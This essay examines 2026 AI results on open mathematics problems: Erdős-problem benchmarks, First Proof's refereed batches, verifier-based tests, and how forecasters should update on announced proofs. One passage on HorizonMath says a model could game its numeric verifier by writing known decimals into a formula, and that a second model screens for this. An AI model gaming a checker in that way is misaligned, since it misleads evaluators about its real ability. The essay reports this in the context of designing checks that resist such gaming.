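A graph is bipartite if you can split its vertices into two groups with no edges inside either group. Problem #74 concerns infinite graphs in which you can make the subgraph on any $n$ vertices bipartite by deleting at most $f(n)$ edges. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi suspected that such a graph could need infinitely many colours however slowly $f$ grows. Astra proved that three colours always suffice if $f$ grows slowly enough.

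Problem #126 concerns the number of primes that divide at least one sum of two numbers from a set of $n$ different natural numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán proved that there are at least a constant times $\log n$ such primes, and Erdős later asked for any faster-growing bound. Astra found three different proofs, with bounds that grow like $n^{1/8}$, $n^{1/3}$ and $n^{1/2}$. Bloom's first impression is that its six disproofs of #74 also contain three different arguments. This variety is mild evidence that Astra worked the solutions out, because reciting a memorized proof would probably produce the same one each time. All of the solutions could still rely on familiar methods.

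Problem #548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, has the most surprising solution. The conjecture is that a graph with $n$ vertices and more than $(k-2)n/2$ edges contains every tree with $k$ vertices, for any $k\le n$. Astra's proof is short. Put the vertices in some order $v_1,\dots,v_n$, and count the pairs of an ordering and a position $j\ge2$ for which an edge joins $v_1$ and $v_j$. If the graph has $m$ edges, there are $2m(n-1)!$ such pairs. An inductive argument shows that, for any tree $T$ with $k$ vertices,

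$$2m(n-1)!\;\le\;C(T)+(k-2)\,n!,$$

where $C(T)$ counts the pairs in which $v_1,\dots,v_j$ contain a copy of $T$ with its root at $v_1$. If the graph contains no copy of $T$, then $C(T)=0$. Dividing by $2(n-1)!$ gives $m\le(k-2)n/2$, which proves the conjecture.

Bloom had warned that some problems on his list might have surprisingly simple solutions. Specialists had failed to solve this one for more than sixty years, so it was reasonable to list it as difficult, but even an expert can't reliably tell in advance how long the shortest proof will be. Problem #571 concerns the possible growth rates of the number of edges in graphs that avoid a given bipartite graph, and Bloom considers its proof the most difficult of the five. People will need some time to establish how that proof relates to the large body of earlier work on the question.

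A model that fails a problem in this benchmark may have found a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean. The AI's original disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but its Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the disproof relied on a deep theorem that Mathlib didn't yet contain. A model could have found that disproof within the budget and still scored zero. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a solution to a famous unsolved problem, although mathematicians often regard such a result as settling the question for now.

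### First Proof's unpublished problems

The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have already solved but not published. This guarantees that every problem has a solution, and the mathematicians can say how long each one took them to solve.

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could take part, and the organizers didn't grade the answers. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos say they "AI-solved" two of the ten, pending an audit, and that one prompt isn't enough. OpenAI called its own attempt "a fast sprint" and acknowledged that the process wasn't as clean as a controlled evaluation should be. The organizers fixed the questions but not the budget, the number of attempts or the amount of human help, so nobody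 could calculate a meaningful success rate.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter second batch of ten problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. The authors registered statements in advance about the difficulty and novelty of their solutions. They also tried the problems on several public models, under an arrangement that kept the companies from retaining the data, and dropped two because published results gave the answer too easily. None of those models solved any of the remaining ten.

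The organizers ran four systems on their own cloud machines for up to 24 hours, with no human input after the start. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were scaffolds, which First Proof calls harnesses, built by academic teams at UCLA, at Princeton, and jointly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus. The ETH and Aarhus system, ProofCouncil, lost one answer to a technical fault, which left 39 to grade. Two or three of the 30 referees graded each answer without knowing which system had written it.

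An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A gap counted as minor if the referee trusted a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone checking the fix. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave a passing answer. For two others, the best answer needed major revisions. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

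The score of seven out of ten combines the results of four systems, so it overstates what a typical system can do. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports a score of six or seven for the best single system. First Proof's later figures imply scores of seven for ProofCouncil and five for ChatGPT.

The time people took to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. No system made substantial progress on Larry Guth's geometry problem, which had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time. One system solved a problem about random heat equations that had taken its three authors four to five weeks in total. The system's approach differed from theirs and impressed the referees.

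The registered statements were most useful for Richard Schwartz's problem, an unpublished variant of his own published theorem about how short a paper Möbius band can be. He wrote beforehand that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. He added that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof, which already contained most of the idea behind the solution. Several answers reused his terminology and labels without citing him.

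### The third batch

First Proof (2026) ran a third batch in October, with five systems and ten new problems whose human proofs were at most 12 pages long. Wrong answers now lose points, to encourage systems to leave problems they can't solve blank. ProofCouncil answered nine correctly for $1,888, and its base model, GPT-6 Astra, answered seven on its own for $36. Both had solved two fewer in the second batch, when ProofCouncil cost $3,200 and ChatGPT cost $117. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and run, made major errors in every answer it submitted and cost about $2,000.

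Ten problems are enough to detect a difference this large. ProofCouncil solved nine problems that the Kimi system didn't, and the reverse never happened. If the two were equally good, each of those nine problems would be a coin toss, and ProofCouncil would win all nine only one time in 512. ProofCouncil's improvement from seven problems solved to nine is much less certain. Across the two batches, it succeeded in sixteen of twenty attempts. If it hadn't improved and the batches were equally hard, nine or more of those successes would fall in the later batch about 29% of the time. ProofCouncil probably did improve, since its base model is newer and the limit on proof length went up, but the counts alone don't establish it.

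ProofCouncil's two extra answers cost about $926 each, while Astra's seven cost $5 each. If a company quotes a success rate without the budget, readers can't tell which of these systems it resembles.

### Answers that a program can check

Two older benchmarks avoid both Lean and human referees by asking for an object that is hard to find but easy to check. The Hadamard matrix of order 668, for example, took two decades to find, but a short program can check it by confirming that its rows are perpendicular. HorizonMath has 101 problems on exact formulas for numbers, optimization, and constructing objects that may not exist. FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50 problems from working mathematicians, each with its own verifier program. In January 2026, Epoch AI first announced benchmarking on unsolved problems, according to its *AI in math*.

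The verifiers aren't always reliable. HorizonMath accepts a proposed formula if its value matches a known number to many decimal places. But a model could write those decimals into the formula, so HorizonMath uses a second language model to reject such formulas. HorizonMath describes accepted formulas as "best regarded as conjectures until proven". In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems from its set because their verifiers wouldn't recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

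Some of the tasks may also be impossible. If the task is to find a certain matrix and no such matrix exists, a model gets no credit even for proving that. Epoch estimates that this applies to 10–40% of its open problems, so a perfect solver might score only 60%. If the problem is stated in Lean, a model can get credit by proving the negation instead. But the statement might be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither a proof nor a disproof exists.

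Most open problems don't fit this format, because mathematicians usually want a proof of a general statement. For instance, no program could confirm the Erdős–Sós conjecture by checking a single object.

OEIS Open uses Lean, like FrontierMath Erdős, but has 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which Tsoukalas and colleagues had AI translate into Lean. The larger number of problems allows a more precise estimate of a model's success rate. If a model solved 15 of the 492, about 3%, the exact 95% interval would run from 1.7% to 5%, compared with 0.4% to 10% for two out of 68. But Adamczewski and Bloom say the conjectures' significance is uncertain. If the conjectures are unimportant, a precise success rate on them may be less useful than a rough one on important problems.

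*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) samples at random from OpenConjecture, its dataset of conjectures that mathematicians made themselves. A random sample can show how models do on ordinary conjectures, whereas Bloom's list was meant to contain the best ones.

### Comparing the designs

| Test | Difficulty | Would a solution be new? | Grading | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | Chosen to be hard, with no upper limit | Yes, while the problem is open | Lean | Up to $300 of computation per attempt |
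| First Proof | Each problem has a short human proof | No, its author already has one | Expert referees | About 30 referees per batch |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Unsolved, and some may be impossible | Yes | A separate program for each problem | Writing and testing the programs |
| HorizonMath | Unsolved, and some may be impossible | Yes, but some answers lack a proof | Programs, with an AI check for tricks | Building reliable checks |
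| OEIS Open | Varies, and significance is uncertain | Yes, if nobody has proved it elsewhere | Lean | Checking AI translations of the statements |

A test with known answers can also be quick to grade. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch's main set of problems with known answers. The same model solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch, and its pre-release version solved 3% of Bloom's list. The scores probably differ so much mainly because of which problems were chosen. People had already solved every problem in the first two tests, and First Proof also limited the length of the human proof, but nobody had solved any of Bloom's 68.

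Jiang and colleagues argue that scoring well on a benchmark and solving an open problem are different achievements that shouldn't be measured on a single scale. The scores support this view, since Astra's 98% on Tier 4 would have been almost useless for predicting whether the system would solve 3% or 30% of Bloom's conjectures.

The grading method also affects how easily a test can be reused. When a new model comes out, Epoch can run it on the same conjectures and grade its answers with Comparator. First Proof has to find and pay referees again, and it also needs new problems once it has published the solutions. But referees can assess things that a Lean check can't, such as citations. In the third batch, they judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers.

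### How 3% and hundreds of solutions can both be right

Five weeks after Epoch published Astra's 3% score, OpenAI released its October results, which claimed full solutions to about 234 problems. That is 5.9% of the roughly 4,000 problems attempted, well inside the interval of 0.4% to 10% for Astra's score. A system with a true success rate of 5.9% would solve two or fewer of 68 problems about 23% of the time. The two reports seem to contradict each other mainly because one gives a percentage and the other a count. Even a 3% success rate would produce about 120 solutions from 4,000 problems.

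The two tests also counted different things. FrontierMath Erdős counts only results with a complete Lean proof. According to Leech and colleagues' figures, about 156 of OpenAI's October problems had one, or 3.9% of those attempted. The closeness to 3% is partly coincidence, because the models and problems were different and some of the 156 may be special cases that Epoch wouldn't count.

OpenAI's October model also seems to be much better than Astra was at $300 per problem. In September, Epoch AI described AI breakthroughs on problems of this calibre as "real but still fairly uncommon". The web page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark shows that by 29 October, 17 of its 68 conjectures had solutions, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Astra had found five of the 17. At least five of the other 12 must be conjectures on which Astra had already failed two or more times, because Adamczewski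 and Bloom had tested it at least twice on all but seven of the conjectures it hadn't solved.

The 25% figure (17 out of 68) combines everyone's successes, at any cost and after any number of attempts, so it isn't a benchmark score. It is still more informative than a company's own list of successes, because Bloom chose the problems before anyone had solved them.

The new solutions make the benchmark harder to use in future. The models Epoch had evaluated by the end of October could not have learned them in training, because none had training data from after June. For later models, Epoch plans to remove every conjecture that was solved before the model's training cutoff and to compare all models on the rest. For a model trained on data up to the end of October, that would leave 51 of the original 68 conjectures. These are likely to be the harder ones, so an equally capable model would score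 lower on them than on the full set. A model that solved none of the 51 could still have a true success rate of up to 7% on such problems.

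## How a checked claim should change a forecast

A test on fixed problems gives you a success rate. Forecasters usually want something else, such as a date for a particular theorem or an idea of how fast research will go next year. The quantities they most often forecast are:

- whether anyone will solve a named problem by a given date
- the share of a list that a model can solve at a fixed budget
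- the cost of a solution, with the failures included
- the speed of research in general

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis resolved every forecast of the first kind about that problem. It is much weaker evidence about how many of the unsolved conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős a model could settle for $300 each. It is relevant to research outside mathematics only if skill at proofs carries over to other work.

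### One announcement, three updates

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. If you think a hypothesis $H$ has a 20% chance of being true, your odds are 1 to 4. When you learn some evidence $E$, you multiply the odds by how much likelier that evidence is if $H$ is true:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

Suppose a new model is either strong, and solves 10% of well-known open problems, or weak, and solves 0.1%. You initially think there is a 20% chance that it is strong. The company then announces that it has solved a famous problem, and the solution passes every check. How much you should change your estimate depends on how the company selected that problem.

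| How the problem was chosen | Chance of an announcement if strong | Chance if weak | Ratio | New chance that the model is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only one attempted, named in advance | 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 96% |
| Best of ten | 65% | 1% | 65 | 94% |
| Best of 4,000 | nearly 100% | 98% | 1.02 | 20.3% |

In the last case you learn almost nothing, because even a weak model would have produced something to announce. Knowing the number of successes would give you most of the missing information.

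Reporting the best result from a short list of problems weakens the evidence only a little. OpenAI tried its model on all the open Millennium problems and a few other high-impact ones before it concentrated on Navier–Stokes, which is close to the middle row. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence still. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues that people had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his point that with earlier results one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

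### What a failed check does to the update

The table assumes that every announcement reports a real solution. Let $f$ be the chance that the company would announce one when it had none, because of an error, an unintended reading of the problem or an old paper that nobody had found. For the problem named in advance, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.1+0.9f}{0.001+0.999f}.$$

If the false-alarm rate $f$ is 5%, the ratio falls from 100 to about 3, and the chance that the model is strong rises only to 42%. If checks bring $f$ down to 0.1%, the ratio is about 50 and the chance is 93%. If the model is weak, solutions to famous problems are so rare that even a small false-alarm rate would account for most announcements.

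A claim that fails a check can still be evidence about something else. In October 2025, GPT-5 found solutions to ten Erdős problems in the existing literature. It was about equally likely to find them whether or not it could prove new theorems, so this should have raised forecasts of AI literature search and left forecasts of AI proofs unchanged. The embarrassing announcement was not a reason to lower forecasts of AI proofs either, because nobody had learned that GPT-5 had tried to prove those statements and failed.

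Human steering works similarly, and the Riemann proof is the most important case. Alpöge writes in the letter announcing it that he had the pair combining two quite different ideas from a toy setting, that "I guided us to the right situation", and that from there "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with suggesting a chain of theta lifts (a way of moving between families of highly symmetric functions) whose length grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes that the proof examines.

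The proof is very strong evidence of what a leading number theorist can do with Claude. It hardly helps you decide whether Claude could have found it alone, because the same proof could have appeared either way. Rerunning Claude with only the problem statement would help you tell.

### Dating a capability

An AI system may be able to solve a problem before a solution is announced, because someone first has to try the system on the problem and publish the result. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September because of a rumour, and without the rumour its model might have gone untested on the problem for weeks. A burst of announcements can therefore reflect more people trying as well as better models.

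Rerunning older models on the same problem gives a better date for when an ability arrived. If one model fails and its successor succeeds under the same conditions, the ability probably arrived between them. Adamczewski and Bloom list the lack of such comparisons as a weakness of the public evidence, and their benchmark provides a few. Astra disproved Erdős #74 on every attempt, while the other four models each failed once, so the ability to do this at $300 per problem probably arrived with Astra in the summer of 2026. An older model might have succeeded with more money or more attempts, so the date applies only to that budget. Older models can't have seen the solution in training, so a rerun without web access isn't contaminated by it.

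The published literature changes too. In August, Howlett (2026) reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. Three months later Alpöge and Claude had a proof. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so some of the progress came from mathematics that didn't exist in August. To separate the effect of new mathematics from that of a better model, someone would have to give the August model the October papers, and give the November model only what was public in August.

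Unreleased models cause the opposite error, an underestimate of what AI can do. OpenAI describes the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and training had begun only eight days before the agents reached the proof. Anyone who judged the state of AI that week from publicly available models would have missed this advance. For a forecast of what the public can do with AI, a model's release date and price matter more.

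### What forecasters expected

Sceptics who doubted that an AI system would solve a Millennium Prize Problem were right until the middle of 2025. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 73 forecasters put the chance of it happening before July 2025 at 1% (clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*). A similar question on the play-money market Manifold, *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, resolved to No.

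A few people forecast from base rates. In the comments on Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved*, a trader counted 500 years of "cumulative problem time" and one solution, which gives each problem a 1 in 500 chance of being solved per year. The chance that at least one of six problems is solved within seven years is then about 8%. This method was sensible as long as the people solving the problems stayed much the same.

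Daniel Litt, the number theorist who later checked the unit distance proof, left the most useful record because he put numbers on his views and revised them publicly. In March 2025 he gave Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, odds of 3 to 1 that by 2030 AI would not be writing papers as good as the best of 2025. Besiroglu (2025) gives the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. The papers must be in number theory and match the quality of those in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025. The AI gets no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computation per paper, and Litt is the judge.

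That July, after AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In an interview with Epoch AI from around the start of 2026, he gave the hypothesis a 15% chance of being proved by anyone within ten years and predicted that AI working alone would solve no Millennium problems in that time. His estimate for the bet was still near 25%, though he thought that was a little low.

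In February 2026, Daniel Litt published the essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes the line that drew the most attention: "I now expect to lose this bet." By April, the Manifold market on the bet put Besiroglu's chance of winning at 63%.

The bet runs until March 2030, and none of this year's famous results settles it. The Navier–Stokes proof cost far more than $100,000, and Alpöge guided the Riemann proof. Gowers thought the unit distance proof was good enough for the *Annals*, but Litt and Besiroglu also required a repeatable ability, so that one odd counterexample wouldn't count. OpenAI's October theorem on the zeros of the zeta function comes closest to qualifying, if its cost was low enough.

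Litt predicted the method of the Riemann hypothesis proof better than its date. He singled out the hypothesis because mathematicians had long ago proved an analogue for curves over finite fields, which showed roughly what a proof should look like. He had in mind André Weil's proof, but Alpöge calls his own argument a descendant of a different proof, by Sergei Stepanov. Litt saw no comparable ideas for the Hodge conjecture. If he is right, the Riemann proof should raise the odds of solving the Hodge conjecture by less than people might expect from the proof's fame.

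Crowds did no better. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) expected an AI solution to a Millennium problem in December 2033. By June 2026, after the unit distance disproof and three months before Navier–Stokes, their median had moved to December 2035, and the chance they gave to a date before 2030 had fallen from 39% to 26.5%. The forecast moved in the wrong direction, though the movement means little because there were only 14 to 17 forecasters, many of whom may never have returned to the question.

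The Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as late as July 2026 and around 2035 just before the proof. Mowshowitz again allows for outdated forecasts, and assumes that people really expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035 but nowhere near 2026.

Those who expected more from AI also mostly underestimated how fast it would progress. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* put the chance at 31%. In November 2025, the 230 forecasters on Metaculus's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) put it at 38%. The sceptics erred more overall, and nearly all of their error was in 2026. The enthusiasts' worst mistakes in this period were about what had already happened, as with Weil's announcement in October 2025. But all these forecasts failed because of the same few events,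 so they are closer to one large mistake than to ten independent ones.

When someone asked Claude how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Mowshowitz thought its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence, since people are more likely to ask when they have heard something. OpenAI's researchers did better when they took a rumour seriously.

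The other episode came after the proof, when a real-money market on whether someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 went from 5% to over 50% in about a week. This multiplied the odds by at least 19, as if traders thought the Riemann proof was at least 19 times more likely if P versus NP would be resolved by then than if it wouldn't. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, although he thinks 5% had been too low.

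### Rules for deciding what counts

A forecast of "AI solves a Millennium problem" can come out differently depending on the rule for resolving it. The table applies four rules to the autumn's two best-known proofs. The second is from Metaculus, the third from Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?*, and the last from a contract on Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*

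| Rule | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Riemann proof by Alpöge and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts a proof of the formal statement | Met in September | Met in November |
| AI works independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Needs a journal, and a decision on whether coordinating the agents was help | Probably fails, because Alpöge guided the search |
| AI is the principal solver, with journal publication and general acceptance | Needs a journal and time | Arguable |
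| The Clay Institute awards a prize for a positive proof | Probably fails, because it is a disproof | Late 2028 at the earliest |

The date in the last row comes from the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022). A solution must appear in a suitable refereed publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed study, a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, examines it. The institute can give part of the prize to someone whose earlier work was crucial. If it can't decide who deserves the credit, it may choose not to award the prize.

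Traders seem to have overlooked the waiting period. In June 2026 they put the chance of a prize before 2028 at 13% on the Solflare contract, but a prize that early would have required a solution published by the end of 2025, and nobody knew of one. Unless the institute changed its rules, the price should have been close to zero however good AI became. A sceptic who bet against a prize before 2028 will probably win the bet, even though they were wrong about the mathematics.

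The Clay Mathematics Institute is in no hurry to change its prize rules. In September, its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled" and called the evaluation process "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. After the Riemann proof, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledged that formal verification was far less developed when the rules were written, but defended the rules' principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

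That standard is reasonable for a prize but poor for measuring AI, because it adds years of delay that have nothing to do with the model. Journal acceptance adds a shorter delay of the same kind. A Lean proof gives the quickest and clearest answer if people have agreed on the formal statement beforehand, as they had for the Riemann hypothesis. A Lean proof can't show who did the work, so a forecaster who cares about that should ask a separate question and say what records would answer it. Litt's bet is meant to measure quality directly, but it depends on the judgement of one of the two people with money at stake.

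Even a well-resolved forecasting question can measure the wrong thing. Litt came to see his bet as a poor proxy for whether AI would outdo people at mathematical research in general. Some mathematicians already produce *Annals* papers more cheaply than he does, but he still proves theorems that they don't.

### From proofs to other research

Many people follow these results to learn about research outside mathematics, including AI research. OpenAI published some direct evidence in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

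Proof ability may carry over to other work because a long proof requires a system to plan, keep track of thousands of steps, notice its own mistakes and abandon approaches that aren't working. In 2025 Litt named long context, long-term planning and consistency among the obstacles to AI research in mathematics, and said they also kept AI from doing many other jobs. If so, systems that have overcome them in mathematics have probably made progress on them elsewhere. A formal proof of 17 million lines is also a very large piece of software. OpenAI reported that its Navier–Stokes model had improved across its benchmarks, including mathematics.

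Yudkowsky adds that the methods should work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. A researcher can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, much as Lean can check a proof. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, AI is speeding up work at OpenAI, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded in September by calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

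The opposing argument is that mathematics is special because answers are so easy to check. If a system gets a task right 5% of the time and a perfect checker tests every answer, 60 attempts give it a 95% chance of finding a right one. If the checker also passes a fifth of the wrong answers, only about 21% of the answers that pass will be right, and more attempts won't improve that share. The same system can therefore look brilliant or unreliable depending on the checker. Easy checking also helps in training because it gives the model a clear reward, and unclear rewards were among the obstacles Litt listed.

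Much of research has no such checker. It can take months to learn whether an experiment was worth running, and years to learn whether a question was worth asking. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that the gap exists even within mathematics. Current systems search for objects of a kind that the problem already specifies. In 1936, Alan Turing treated a clerk following a rulebook as something mathematics could study, and no search could begin until he had done so. Gangloff thinks that skill at such searches doesn't transfer to work like Turing's. In *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), posted on 1 September, Litt similarly finds current models still weak at building theories and identifying the right questions.

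Gangloff supports the argument partly by observing that AI's headline results are nearly all constructions and counterexamples. That was a fair description of the systems he discusses, but his paper dates from August, and explicit counterexamples make up only about a fifth of the AI results in Binder's sample. He also says his premise, that these systems only recombine what they have learned, is a conjecture.

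OpenAI's figures don't fit the simplest version of either case. Its agents failed at more than half of the tasks that take a person an afternoon, which shouldn't happen at a company whose models settle famous conjectures if proof ability carried over in full. The agents also did much worse at code, which they can run and test, than at monitoring, which takes judgement. If easy checking explained everything, we would expect the opposite. The difficulty of the tasks may explain this, since code for serving models has to fit a large existing system, while many training runs presumably need little intervention. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, so the percentages depend on what they thought worth trying.

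The contrast with mathematics is also smaller than it looks, because the Riemann proof is the best result from a very large number of attempts, while 46% is an average. The corresponding average in mathematics is 5.9%, the share of attempted problems that OpenAI claimed in October to have fully solved. Those problems were very hard, whereas the 46% is for ordinary ones, so neither rate can be used to predict the other.

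The trend in research tasks therefore deserves more weight than any theorem in a forecast of those tasks. The odds of success rose by a factor of 2.9 between March and October. If they rose by the same factor again, the agents would complete about 71% of such tasks in May 2027, though two data points are a weak basis for a trend. The effect on the speed of research would be smaller. Even if agents could instantly do the work that fills half of a team's hours, the team would at most double its pace, and it would still have to wait for its experiments.

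Some future results would help separate the two cases. If AI systems go on to solve most of Bloom's remaining conjectures while their success at OpenAI's harder research tasks barely improves, easy checking will look like the better explanation. In his Epoch AI interview, Litt named the signs that would impress him: an interesting new definition, a good conjecture, a new theory. Lean can't be used to judge the quality of any of these, so if models began producing them regularly, the case for transfer would become much stronger.
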